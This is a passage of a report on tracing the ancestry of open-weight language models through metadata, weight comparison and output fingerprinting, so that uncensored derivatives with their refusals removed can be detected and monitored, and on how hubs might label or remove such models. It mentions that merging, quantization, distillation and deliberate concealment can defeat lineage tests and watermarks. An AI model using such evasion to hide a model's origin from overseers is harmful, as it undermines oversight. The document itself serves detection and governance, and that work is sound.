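These results are probably too optimistic for a model like Dusk-8B. The test needed a known answer, so it used only models whose parent was already in the hub's data. Tools that fill in `base_model` often add a sentence naming the parent as well, so a repository without the field is more likely to lack the sentence too. The test also included too few merges and quantized copies to show much about them. But the search takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to try it first.

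### Configuration keys and tags

Ajibode and colleagues developed SemFin (Semantic Fingerprinting) to fill in missing metadata. It uses the names of the entries in a model's configuration file, but not their values, together with the repository's tags. Altering a model often changes the list of entries. A fine-tune may lose general text-generation settings such as `temperature` and gain `problem_type`, which describes a classification task. A quantized copy gains entries about its number format.

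Separate classifiers use these clues to predict five fields: the licence, how the model was made, its task, its architecture type and the library used for training. In tests on a collection of 317,133 language models, SemFin predicted the architecture type with 97.7% accuracy and the task with 91.3%. It beat methods that guess from a model's known relatives. Those methods could make no guess for 7.5% to 16.6% of models.

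SemFin labels how a child model was made and under what licence, but it does not predict the parent. Ajibode and colleagues took the links between parents and children from declared data before applying SemFin. Because SemFin ignores values, it discards the contents of `_name_or_path`, the entry most likely to name a parent, so a tracker should read that entry separately.

Their main result is that the number of traceable chains rose from 31,795 to 131,788. The new chains come from filling in missing labels on links that uploaders had already declared. Dusk-8B has no declared parent, so it would not have joined any of them. The abstract gives the increase as 75.9%, but that is the share of the final total that is new, and the number of chains roughly quadrupled.

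The number of licence chains also rose, from 60,965 to 131,356, while the share of licence patterns with a conflict barely changed, from 34.8% to 36.8%. The classifiers learned from the labelled models, so they would tend to reproduce the same patterns in the rest. The similar shares therefore may not mean that the labelled part of the hub was representative.

SemFin mainly helps a tracker choose what to do next. For example, if it predicts that an undocumented model is a merge, the tracker should look for two or more parents. SemFin can't help with the many GGUF repositories that have no configuration file. Ajibode and colleagues also suggest showing its predictions to uploaders as they publish a model.

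### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a child stays close to its parent. Two models trained from scratch end up far apart even if they have the same architecture. Horwitz and colleagues use this to rebuild family trees without any metadata. Their method needs a distance between each pair of models and a clue to which of the two came first:

```text
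distance(u, v) = average over layers of ‖u_layer − v_layer‖

kurtosis(u)    = sum over layers of  E[(w − m)^4] / (E[(w − m)^2])^2

cost(u → v)    = distance(u, v) + a penalty if kurtosis(u) < kurtosis(v)
```

The double bars give the distance between two weight matrices, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. This distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. In the second line, w stands for the weights in a layer, m is their mean and E means the average. Kurtosis is high when a layer has many weights far from the mean. Horwitz and colleagues found that it rises while a model learns general abilities and falls when somebody fine-tunes it for a narrower purpose, so a fine-tune should have lower kurtosis than its parent. The user must specify which kind of training took place, because general training requires reversing the penalty.

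Models made with adapters need a different distance measure. The most common kind of adapter changes each weight matrix in only a few independent directions, so the number of directions in which two models differ indicates their relationship better than the size of the difference does. In one test on such models, using the ordinary distance instead lowered accuracy from 100% to 78%.

The software first groups the models into families by distance. It then finds the minimum directed spanning tree within each family. This tree has one root, gives every other model exactly one parent, contains no loops and has the lowest possible total edge weight.

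Here are invented distances for four members of the Heron family. Heron-8B has the highest kurtosis, followed by the uncensored model, then Dusk-8B, then the story model. The penalty is 1.0, a little over a quarter of the average distance.

| Pair | Distance | Cost if the first is the parent | Cost if the second is the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-8B, Heron-8B-Uncensored | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
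| Heron-8B-Uncensored, Dusk-8B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Heron-8B, Dusk-8B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Heron-8B, Heron-8B-Story | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Heron-8B-Uncensored, Heron-8B-Story | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Dusk-8B, Heron-8B-Story | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

The algorithm starts by giving each model its cheapest parent. The uncensored model and the story model both get Heron-8B, and Dusk-8B gets the uncensored model. Heron-8B's own cheapest parent is the uncensored model, which would create a loop. The cheapest way to break it is to make Heron-8B the root, for a total cost of 9.0:

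```text
Heron-8B
├── Heron-8B-Uncensored
│   └── Dusk-8B
└── Heron-8B-Story
```

The lowest total for a tree with any other root is 10.0. Without the penalty, the same three links would total 9.0 whichever model was the root, so the distances alone would show which models are linked but not which model in each link is the parent.

A small error can change which parent the algorithm assigns to Dusk-8B. If Dusk-8B's kurtosis came out slightly above the uncensored model's, the correct link would have a weight of 4.0, and the algorithm would choose Heron-8B instead because that link has a lower weight, 3.6. It would also choose Heron-8B if the uncensored model were missing from the collection, perhaps because a hub had deleted it, since every model except the root must get a parent from those available. In both cases, the tree would omit the step that removed the refusals.

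Horwitz and colleagues tested the method mostly on image-recognition models with about 86 million weights, roughly a hundredth the size of Heron-8B. They built collections of 105 models descended from five unrelated originals with the same architecture, and counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right. The software got 94% of the links right for full fine-tunes and 96% to 100% for models made with adapters. For a mixture of the two, the paper gives both 83% and 90%. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time.

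The method scored 79% on a deeper family of 121 models. The researchers also tried it on five real versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and recovered three of the four links. These are good results for a method that uses no documentation, but the researchers had made nearly all the models themselves. They did not test whether removing refusals from a language model lowers its kurtosis as ordinary fine-tuning does.

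### The model atlas and newer weight tests

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* proposes a single graph of all public models, in which a model can have several parents. The part published so far covers about 63,000 models and relies on declared parents. To predict missing links, the researchers look for models with similar weights, then apply rules based on how people upload models, taking account of duplicates, quantized copies, upload dates and series of saved versions from one training run.

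The atlas suits language models better than a tree does, because merging, which gives a model several parents, is about 35 times more common among them than among vision models. But the paper lists recovering several parents for one model as an open problem. The paper also uses the graph to guess other missing fields. A vote among models with the same parent predicted the licence correctly 85% of the time and the kind of derivation 80% of the time.

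Newer tools need much less data from each model. *modelDNA* (2026) describes one that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of selected weights, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the full download of a model with 7 billion weights. It compares the sample with stored samples from well-known original models and gives a probability, or gives no answer if the evidence is weak. In testing, it matched all 13 derivatives to the right original out of eight candidates and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

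With so few cases, the true success rate could be as low as 79% and the false alarm rate as high as 2.8%, at the 95% confidence level. The candidates were also all original models, so the same test would presumably match Dusk-8B to Heron-8B. It would not reveal the uncensored step unless the database also included uncensored models.

A model can behave like another without containing any of its weights, because developers sometimes train one model to imitate another's answers, which is called distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a weight test that perfectly separated distilled models from true descendants on small networks and GPT-2, even when the descendants had been compressed. It also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 models, three related and seven not. The test gives the same score whichever model is treated as the parent, so it can't show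 which of two related models was derived from the other.

A model's parent is harder to identify when the candidates are closely related. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that existing tests fail to distinguish models in many lineage comparisons. It proposes splitting each weight matrix into its main components, then using the components' sizes to recognise a model's family and their directions to tell close relatives apart.

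### Testing outputs

Some models can't be examined this way because a company runs them on its own servers under an invented name. The tracker must then rely on what the model writes or, if the service reveals them, on the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

The null hypothesis of a statistical provenance test is usually that the suspect model is independent of the source model. The p-value is the probability of a match at least as strong as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. A small p-value is therefore evidence of a relationship, but it is not the probability that the models are unrelated, which also depends on how plausible the relationship was before the test.

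Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, designed a test with exact p-values. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, and their descendants inherit this pattern. The test measures how predictable the suspect finds each training example and compares that with the example's position in the source's training:

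```text
test statistic = rank correlation between
                 log-probability of each example under the suspect model
                 and the example's position in the source model's training
```

If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no correlation except by chance, even if it learned from the same texts. This is useful because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. However, the tester needs the training data in the order used for training. The developers of Pythia and OLMo, the model families tested, publish it, but for many other families only the developer could run the test. The test also detects descent from a particular training run, so it would link Dusk-8B to Heron-8B without showing whether the uncensored model came between them.

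Another test works without the training data. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 300 prompts per source model that leave it almost undecided between two words. A derivative should favor the same word as its source on most of them. The researchers set the threshold for a match by running the prompts on models known to be unrelated.

To test whether a model derives from a given source model, *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. Teachers catch copying the same way, since two students who share an odd mistake are more suspicious than two who both give the right answer.

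*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with many candidates at once. The method tests whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest. If it does, the method adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the others.

| Test | Access to the suspect | Other requirements | Models tested | Result |
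|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities | Training data in order | Over 40 fine-tunes with 1 to 12 billion weights | p-value of about 1 in 100 million or less for all but six |
| Hu and colleagues, with probabilities | Token probabilities | Source model, unrelated models | 693 derivatives of five models | 88% to 97% detected, up to 0.6% false positives |
| Hu and colleagues, text only | Generated text | Source model, unrelated models | The same 693 | 81% to 98% detected, up to 1.5% false positives |
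| Zhang and colleagues | Generated text | Source model, one unrelated model | 770 pairs | 87.8% detected at 1% false positives |
| Qiu and colleagues | Generated text | List of candidates | 455 models with up to 3 billion weights | All ancestors found in 96% of cases with two among 50 candidates |

These error rates depend heavily on test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues ran Hu and colleagues' method on their own 770 pairs, it detected only 7.1% of related models at a 1% false positive rate. Much of the difference probably comes from prompt format. Base models continue plain text, while chat models are built for prompts with markers around each message, and the main comparison often used one format for the source and the other for the suspect. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% of related models and the new one detected 89.8%. A tracker who can't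 control how a service formats its prompts should therefore not rely on error rates from tests with matching formats.

Even a low false positive rate becomes a problem with many candidates. At a rate of 1%, comparing one suspect model with the 299 original models that Ajibode and colleagues counted in their 2024 study would produce about three false matches and at most one true match. Qiu and colleagues found that older tests returned more false ancestors as the number of candidates grew. Their own method returned an average of 2.1 models when two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors.

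With enough prompts, the list is also guaranteed to include every true ancestor among the candidates at least 95% of the time, but it doesn't show which of them is the direct parent. The researchers used 100,000 prompts, although fewer were often enough.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that needs fewer resources because it compares only the probabilities of a model's first token. The most similar model belonged to the right family for 59.5% of 163 models, compared with 18.4% by chance. The test is too unreliable to identify a parent, but it helps in deciding which candidates to test first.

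*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) comes closest to answering the question about Dusk-8B without access to its weights. A fine-tuned model inherits some of its parent's fit to the parent's training examples. The method uses this to recover the order of descent from token probabilities, so it still needs a service that reveals them. The researchers tested it on 25 family trees.

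### Quantized copies and merges

Quantization makes closely related models harder to tell apart. Converting half the models to 16 or 8 bits per weight lowered the accuracy of Horwitz and colleagues' method by less than one percentage point, but the experiment did not include the roughly 4-bit copies that many people use. If heavy compression moved a copy of Heron-8B-Uncensored a distance of 10 in a more or less random direction, the copy would be 10.0 from its parent and about 10.2 from Heron-8B. It would still be easy to tell that the copy belonged to the Heron family, but hard to tell which of the two models had been compressed.

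A tracker could get around this by quantizing both candidates with the software the redistributor probably used and comparing the results with the copy. If the settings are the same, one of the results may match exactly. Output tests can also work on quantized models. Hu and colleagues included 230 in GGUF format in their tests and usually recognised their families. Most of the fine-tunes they missed had become much worse at general tasks.

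Merges are harder to trace because they have more than one parent, and a tree allows only one. If Midnight-8B were an equal average of the uncensored and story models, it would be about 2.2 from each of them, given the distances in the example. It would be equally far from Heron-8B, its grandparent, so distance alone could not identify the parents.

In a small trial, Horwitz and colleagues correctly identified both parents of every merge. However, they had only three possible parents to choose from, all unrelated to each other, which makes the task much easier. *modelDNA* recovered the proportions in one merge to within 0.011 of the published values. That result is encouraging, but this kind of method still needs the true parents to be among its candidates.

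### Searching a whole hub

Hugging Face's 3 million models make too many pairs to compare in full:

```text
3,000,000 × 2,999,999 / 2 ≈ 4.5 trillion pairs
```

Getting the data is a bigger obstacle than calculating the distances between models. A sample of just 100 to 300 megabytes from every model would total 300 to 900 terabytes. Horwitz and colleagues calculated the distances between 10,000 simulated vision models in 35 seconds on a graphics card. At that speed, 4.5 trillion pairs would take about 36 days, although language models are far larger and would take longer.

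Trackers therefore need to narrow the candidates first, starting with architecture. Fine-tuning normally preserves the number of layers and the sizes of the weight matrices, so trackers can rule out most models by checking their configuration files or GGUF headers. If the 3 million models fell into 300 equal groups, only 15 billion pairs would remain, and someone investigating Dusk-8B alone would have about 10,000 candidates. Real groups are very uneven, so a model with a popular architecture would have far more candidates.

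Upload dates, similar names and the uploader's other models can shorten the list further. This filtering will miss the parent if somebody added or removed layers, or if the parent is no longer on the hub. Many of the tests assume that nobody is trying to defeat them.

### Ancestry and refusals

None of these methods shows whether a model still refuses harmful requests. A descendant of Heron-8B-Uncensored might refuse again after further training, and a direct fine-tune of Heron-8B might have lost its refusals by accident. Zhang and colleagues caution against using their test as the only basis for attribution or enforcement, because a false match can damage someone's reputation.

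To find out whether Dusk-8B is uncensored, somebody has to run it on harmful requests, preferably alongside its known ancestors, as in the compliance tests described earlier. If Dusk-8B complies with 60% of the requests and Heron-8B with 15%, some change between the two models removed most of the refusals. Running Heron-8B-Uncensored on the same requests would help show whether that happened before Dusk-8B's own training.

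## Making lineage records reliable and monitoring new derivatives

The lineage record is easiest to improve at upload, because the uploader usually knows which model a derivative came from. Someone who finds the derivative later may have to compare gigabytes of weights to work that out. Better records would also make it easier to monitor new uncensored models continuously, instead of counting them in an occasional census.

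| Measure at upload | What it establishes | Who bears the cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required parent field | What the uploader claims | Uploaders | Whether the claim is true |
| Suggestions from files | What software recorded | Hub | Parents missing from the files |
| Weight comparison | Whether the model is related to its declared parent | Hub | Often, which of several close relatives is the parent |
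| Persistent identifiers | Which repository and version the uploader meant | Hub | What a deleted model's weights contained |
| Signed files | Which key holder signed the file, and that it hasn't changed since | Publishers, hub | Whether the model card is true |
| AIBOM | What the existing record contains, in a standard format | Whoever generates it | Anything missing from that record |

### Requiring a parent

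A hub could require uploaders to name a new model's parents, mark it as trained from scratch or mark its origin as unknown before it is published. Even if nobody checked the answers, this would separate models that have no parent from models whose uploaders skipped the question. Gaps in the lineage records of the 3 million existing repositories would remain unless the hub also asked owners whenever they edited a repository.

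In their 2026 survey, Ajibode and colleagues asked which changes would help most. Users favoured a compulsory model card template and a requirement to disclose parent models. Publishers preferred standard names, strict version numbers and a visual family tree. These preferences overlap, since a hub can't draw a family tree without knowing the parents.

A hub that wants better lineage data should require uploaders to name the parent model, but not to fill in the rest of the model card. Any new rule would affect many hobbyists who have no documentation staff. According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Naming a parent takes seconds, while writing a full model card takes much longer. A redistributor who uploads thousands of models would only need to change a script once to name the parents.

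Compulsory fields also encourage false answers. A hurried uploader may enter the root model just to fill the field, which is worse than leaving it blank. Choosing "unknown" should therefore be as easy as naming a parent. Trackers can then count the unknowns and test a sample of them. People who want to hide a model's origin will still lie, so compulsory fields would mainly help with uploaders who forget or don't bother to name a parent.

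### Suggesting the answer

The hub could fill in most of the lineage record by reading the uploaded files first. In the invented Heron family, for example, the configuration file of Heron-8B-Uncensored may already contain `developer/Heron-8B`. The upload form could offer that as the parent for the producer to confirm. It could also use the SemFin predictor of Ajibode and colleagues to suggest the licence and the kind of derivation.

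Suggested entries can spread errors because people tend to accept defaults. If the form copied the redistributor's misleading GGUF header, which names Heron-8B, and the redistributor clicked "confirm", the hub would record an artifact of the conversion software as the redistributor's own declaration. For GGUF files, the hub should instead ask which repository the uploader converted and treat the header as a hint about the model family.

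It would also help to record whether a person typed each entry, accepted a suggestion or left it to a script. If a popular tool recorded the wrong parent model, trackers could then find the affected entries.

### Checking the answer against the weights

Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that current methods can't reconstruct the lineage of a whole hub, which may receive thousands of new models a day. Testing whether two particular models are independent, however, takes little computing. A hub could therefore begin by comparing each upload with the parent it declares. For an assumed 5,000 uploads a day, the workloads would be:

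```text
declared parent only:      5,000 × 1          = 5,000 comparisons
500 well-known models:     5,000 × 500        = 2.5 million
every model on the hub:    5,000 × 3,000,000  = 15 billion
```

Checking the declared parent would catch an uploader who names an unrelated model. Comparing uploads with 500 well-known models would also suggest a family for many of the uploads marked "unknown". If the 500 included popular uncensored models, the hub could flag their likely descendants, even when the names and cards don't indicate the connection.

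The check would often miss a redistributor who names Heron-8B as the parent of a copy of Heron-8B-Uncensored, because the copy is related to both. Casper and colleagues also list merges, distillation and deliberate concealment as unsolved problems. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the hub would wrongly challenge up to 50 uploaders a day, so it should ask the uploader about a mismatch rather than block the upload.

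Developers could instead hide an identifying mark, or watermark, in the weights before release. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as quantization, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. A watermark that did survive would appear in all of Heron-8B's descendants, so it would show that a model belongs to that family but not which member is its parent.

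### Keeping a record of deleted models

Hugging Face could store the parent model's name, its permanent number and a hash of its files in each derivative's record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. The number would preserve the link if the parent were renamed, and the hash would show which version of the parent the uploader used.

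When an owner deletes a model, the hub could keep a public entry with its number, hashes, dates and declared parents, but no weights. These entries would cost almost nothing to store, and they would have preserved the lineage of all 936 quantized copies that disappeared with the second-largest redistributor.

Some people delete an account because they no longer want their name associated with it. The hub could remove the account name from the entry and keep the number, which is enough to keep the lineage tree connected. Hashes would also help trackers recognise exact copies on other hubs under new names, but not copies that somebody has quantized again.

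### Signatures and anonymity

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. This protects users if someone takes over a producer's account and replaces the weights. But a signature doesn't verify which model the weights were derived from, because a redistributor could validly sign a card that names the wrong parent.

Signing files would add little unless publishers managed their own keys. If the hub signed everything automatically, the signature would mostly confirm which account a file came from, and the hub already records that.

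A hub can require lineage information without requiring a legal name, because a signing key doesn't have to belong to a named person. A producer can sign every upload under the same pseudonym, so trackers can link the uploads without learning who the producer is. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect checks on customers' identities to shift from developers to hubs and other distributors. Such checks might help an investigator find an uploader, but they wouldn't make the declared parent any more accurate. They would also expose people with good reasons for using a pseudonym, including some safety researchers.

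Some newer systems create stronger evidence by recording the training itself. Erfan and colleagues describe prototypes that sign a record of the data and software during training, and others that rely on secure hardware or public logs. A record that also included a hash of the starting weights would be good evidence of parentage. A company could use such a record to show that its model doesn't descend from an uncensored one, but a hobbyist altering a model at home has little reason to create one. Cryptographic proofs of training that keep the data secret still require far too much computation for models with billions of weights, according to Casper and colleagues.

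### AI bills of materials

The two main formats for an AIBOM, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as formats for listing the components of ordinary software. In CycloneDX, part of the entry for the producer's model might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "producer/Heron-8B-Uncensored",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
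        "name": "developer/Heron-8B"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A standard format is useful because other software can read it. A company could search the AIBOMs of all its products for descendants of Heron-8B, much as it already searches its software inventories for a faulty library. The same record could also move with a model from one hub to another.

A generated record can't be more accurate or complete than its source. For example, the generator that Erfan and colleagues tested, from the software security foundation OWASP, can't supply a parent model that the repository doesn't name.

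In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60% of publishers and 35% of users expected resistance to a compulsory SPDX profile for AI. Fewer expected resistance to tools that generate AIBOMs (32% of publishers and 20% of users), but no publisher named these tools as a potential improvement. One publisher compared tracking every data source and library to counting "every grain of sand on a beach", and some users worried that the tools would produce unreliable results.

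That is a reasonable complaint about an AIBOM that tries to list everything. A hub could avoid most of the work by generating a short AIBOM from the parent, licence and file hashes it already holds. Companies that need more detail could ask their suppliers for it.

### What a monitor should measure

Sokhansanj's pipeline in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* is a good starting point for a standing monitor. Its code and data are public, the scraper is incremental, and another script collects download counts. Sokhansanj also suggests using automated grading to test uncensored models as they appear.

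A monitor could run this on a schedule and add a search of prolific producers' accounts, as 10a Labs did. The graph method of Lin and colleagues could then look for models with uninformative cards among all declared derivatives. The monitor would need to track at least these six things:

| Measure | Schedule | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| New originals | Collect weekly, publish monthly | Count by upload date and root family |
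| Copies per original | Monthly | Count each original's copies 90 days after its upload |
| Days to the first uncensored version | Daily for 60 days after a major release | Subtract the release date from the upload date of the first altered model shown to comply |
| Downloads | Weekly | Use last-month figures and compare only within a file format |
| Registries reached | Monthly | Count the other hubs and registries with a copy after 90 days |
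| Behaviour | Quarterly | Run a sample on harmful requests |

A yearly census would be too slow. If taken each October, it would have missed the surge in originals that began in November 2025 for almost a year. The mix of models can also change quickly, and monitoring that reported only totals would miss this. According to 10a Labs, the share of new uncensored repositories derived from Chinese developers' models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025.

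Counting each original model's copies at a fixed time after its upload makes the counts comparable. Otherwise, a model uploaded last week would seem unpopular only because redistributors had not yet copied it.

The number of days from a release to its first uncensored version may be the most useful figure for developers, because it measures how long ordinary users had only the version trained to refuse. Leaving out models that have no uncensored version yet makes uncensoring look faster than it is. Suppose seven of ten new models have uncensored versions after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20 days, and the other three have none after 60 days. The median is 3 days for the seven but 7 days for all ten, which is the figure to publish.

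Producers can certainly work fast. One in the 10a Labs census covered 72 model families in 79 days.

### How to sample for behaviour

Casper and colleagues call for infrastructure that can evaluate thousands of models, but a quarterly sample would need far less. Each quarter, a monitor could test 300 models: 100 labelled originals, 100 labelled copies and 100 unlabelled derivatives of popular models. It would run each model and a known ancestor on the same 50 requests, producing 30,000 answers if every model has a different ancestor. With 100 models per group, the estimate of each group's uncensored share would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

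The unlabelled sample shows what the searches miss. Even if none of its 100 models are uncensored, up to 3% of the group they came from could be, at the 95% confidence level. For a family like Qwen, with at least 113,000 derivatives in March 2026, that could mean about 3,400 undetected models. The monitor should therefore combine results from several quarters before claiming that its searches find nearly all uncensored models.

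Grading would have to be automatic. In Sokhansanj's tests, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human labels 94% of the time, so it could replace a commercial grader at lower cost. At that rate, it would still disagree with human labels on about 1,800 answers per quarter. Several people should check a few hundred answers each quarter, especially when the grader or the requests change. Keeping the same grader and most of the same requests would make it easier to distinguish changes in the models from changes in the test.

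### From a finding to an action

The people running a monitor should decide in advance which findings require a response. For example, the monitor could send an alert when the number of new originals in a month is more than double the average of the previous six. According to 10a Labs' figures, producers uploaded about 238 originals in November 2025, up from an earlier average of about 89 a month. This rule would have triggered an alert in that first month of the surge, assuming the preceding six months were close to the average.

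| Finding | Who should act | Action |
|---|---|---|
| New originals more than double | Monitor | Find the cause, update search terms and run an extra behaviour sample |
| A capable model has an uncensored version within days | Developer | Assume the same for the next release when deciding whether to publish its weights |
| A model gives seriously dangerous help in testing | Monitor | Report it privately to the hub and the original developer |
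| A declared parent is wrong | Hub | Ask the uploader to correct it and check the model's descendants |
| A large redistributor disappears | Monitor | Count which originals still have copies after 7, 30 and 90 days |

Nobody can recall published weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge an open-weight model by what a capable user could get out of it after altering it, and use monitoring to guide the next generation of models. If monitoring showed that an uncensored version appeared in three days, a developer would find it hard to base a release decision on the model's refusals.

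Private reports have worked for a related problem. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study of malicious code hidden in model files, describes how Hugging Face removed a reported model within two days. Malicious code is an easier case because hardly anyone defends its presence on a hub, so this example doesn't show how a hub would respond to a report about an uncensored model.

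### Who can see which data

No single organisation can see the whole path from an original model to its users.

| Possible monitor | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Every upload, deleted repositories, account details, detailed download records | Copies elsewhere, use on private machines |
| Original developer | Its own training data and unpublished tests, misuse of its hosted models | Who downloads or runs other people's derivatives |
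| Public institute | Public data from many hubs, confidential data that companies agree to share | Hub and developer records without an agreement or legal power |
| Outside researchers | Public files and metadata, totals of downloads per repository | Downloads per user, most deleted models, private repositories |

The hub has by far the best data, including the detailed download records that Longpre and colleagues used. Outsiders can get download totals only for the last month or for all time, and for some repositories they can't get even those. But a hub has a commercial interest in looking popular and safe, so it shouldn't be the only one to publish the figures.

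Developers can contribute information that nobody else has. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for misuse of comparable hosted models, monitor publicly hosted derivatives and share early warnings. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so at least one developer has endorsed the idea. In practice, developers seem to do less than the framework suggests. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including one from Z.AI, and found no mention of provenance work. Some companies may do such work without reporting it.

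Outside researchers can sometimes collect usage data themselves. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics investigated popular image applications on Hugging Face and set up its own, finding that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. Studies like this can show what people ask for, which download counts don't. But they cover only people who use a hosted application, and researchers who run one have to protect the privacy of users who don't know they are being studied.

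A public institute would be the best choice to run the monitor because it could test dangerous behaviour under controlled conditions, keep sensitive results confidential and combine data from competing hubs. The hub should supply daily totals of unique downloaders and a list of deletions, neither of which requires identifying users. Until the hub agrees to share this data, the institute could start with public data, and outside researchers could check its counts by running the same code.

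### Whether anyone runs such a monitor

Several groups do some of this monitoring, but no government, hub or developer is known to publish a regular series with all six measures. 10a Labs and Sokhansanj produced snapshots. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, describes a pilot benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism compared major closed and open-weight models and found almost no safeguards in the altered ones. The benchmark is a useful template for the behaviour tests. NCITE (2026), an American counterterrorism research centre, demonstrated uncensored models to members of Congress in April 2026 and has published a brief on them, but this work is more education than monitoring.

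The closest thing to an ongoing count of uncensored models is a public catalogue of models altered by one popular method. It lists more than 15,000 models, including quantized copies, from over 3,600 accounts. Its hourly updates show that frequent collection is already feasible. The catalogue also illustrates a problem for any monitor, because a complete public list helps people find uncensored models.

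A list of uncensored models adds fairly little to what anyone can find by typing "uncensored" into a hub's search box. A ranking of which models comply most readily with dangerous requests would be much more helpful to someone planning harm. A monitor could publish totals, trends and methods, give the models' names to researchers who need to check the work, and keep individual models' scores confidential. The public would then find its results harder to verify than Sokhansanj's, which include the tested models' names and answers. That loss is worth accepting for dangerous capabilities, but there is no good reason to withhold the totals.

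Producers might also respond to new upload rules by moving to another hub. A rule that accepts "unknown" as an answer and allows pseudonyms gives them little reason to leave an audience as large as Hugging Face's, but stricter rules might drive them away. The 10a Labs census didn't cover ModelScope, so if producers moved there, a similar count would show fewer uncensored models even if they had made just as many. Any hub that changes its rules should arrange for someone to count new uploads on the other hubs for several months before and after the change.

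## Deciding what a hub should remove, label or restrict

When a hub finds an uncensored model, it can leave the model alone, label it, hide it from search, make users accept conditions before downloading, remove the repository or close the uploader's account. Each option after the first applies to a repository or an account, but the same model may be in several repositories under different names. The effect of an action therefore depends on how well the hub knows the model's lineage.

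| Action | What the hub needs to know about lineage | What the action leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Nothing | Everything |
| Label | Which copies and descendants behave the same way | Who can download the model, and what it will answer |
| Hide from search | Every repository with the same model, whatever its name | Direct links and outside search engines |
| Require users to accept conditions | Every copy without conditions | Anyone willing to click "accept", and earlier downloads |
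| Remove the repository | Which other repositories contain the model or a merge of it | Copies in other accounts, on other sites and on disks |
| Close the account | Which of its models break the rules, and which other models descend from them | Copies elsewhere, and the uploader's ability to open a new account |

Suppose people download Heron-8B-Uncensored 1,000 times a month from the producer and 4,000 times as the redistributor's quantized copy. If the hub puts conditions only on the producer's repository, four fifths of the downloads are unaffected, and anyone who dislikes the conditions can download the copy instead. The hub could treat quantized copies like the models they were made from without testing each one, because they behave in much the same way. It would have to test merges and further fine-tunes, because they may refuse requests that the uncensored model answers.

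Closing an account is the least targeted option. Closing that of the third-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs census would remove over 25,000 ordinary models along with a few hundred uncensored ones. ConductAtlas, a service that archives and analyses companies' terms, notes that a closed account also loses its datasets and community posts. Hugging Face's policy sets no notice period and doesn't specify when the company will close an account instead of removing a single model.

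Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) lists what the company considers doing when users flag a model as high risk: showing it less in the trending tab and in feeds, asking the owner to restrict access, asking the owner to make it private, or disabling it. The two requests depend on the owner agreeing. Flagging a model also opens a conversation on the repository's community tab, which suits a complaint about a missing licence better than a warning that a model gives good instructions for a weapon.

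When Hugging Face disables a model, the page stays up with a notice that the content infringes the content policy. The notice doesn't identify the rule. The page also loses its model card, so a removal can hide the parent model the uploader declared. This is another reason for a hub to keep a public lineage entry for deleted models.

### What Hugging Face's policy forbids

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas last captured it on October 21, 2026 and has recorded no change since its captures began (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy bans illegal content and all sexual content involving minors. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* also lists nonconsensual sexual content, other people's private information and material that infringes intellectual property.

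The rules most relevant to hacking are in a clause that also covers spam, cryptomining and trading rewards for likes. The clause, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

None of these rules mentions refusals. The closest one requires uploaders to take appropriate steps, before uploading anything, to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals presumably increases that risk, so a strict reading could cover a large share of uncensored models. But ConductAtlas lists the rule under a heading about Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere, and Hugging Face plainly doesn't enforce it that strictly.

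A further clause lets Hugging Face moderate content outside the listed categories, case by case, as machine learning develops. ConductAtlas points out that the clause gives no criteria, process or notice requirements. Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court settlement body, but without criteria they would find it hard to argue that Hugging Face had misapplied the clause.

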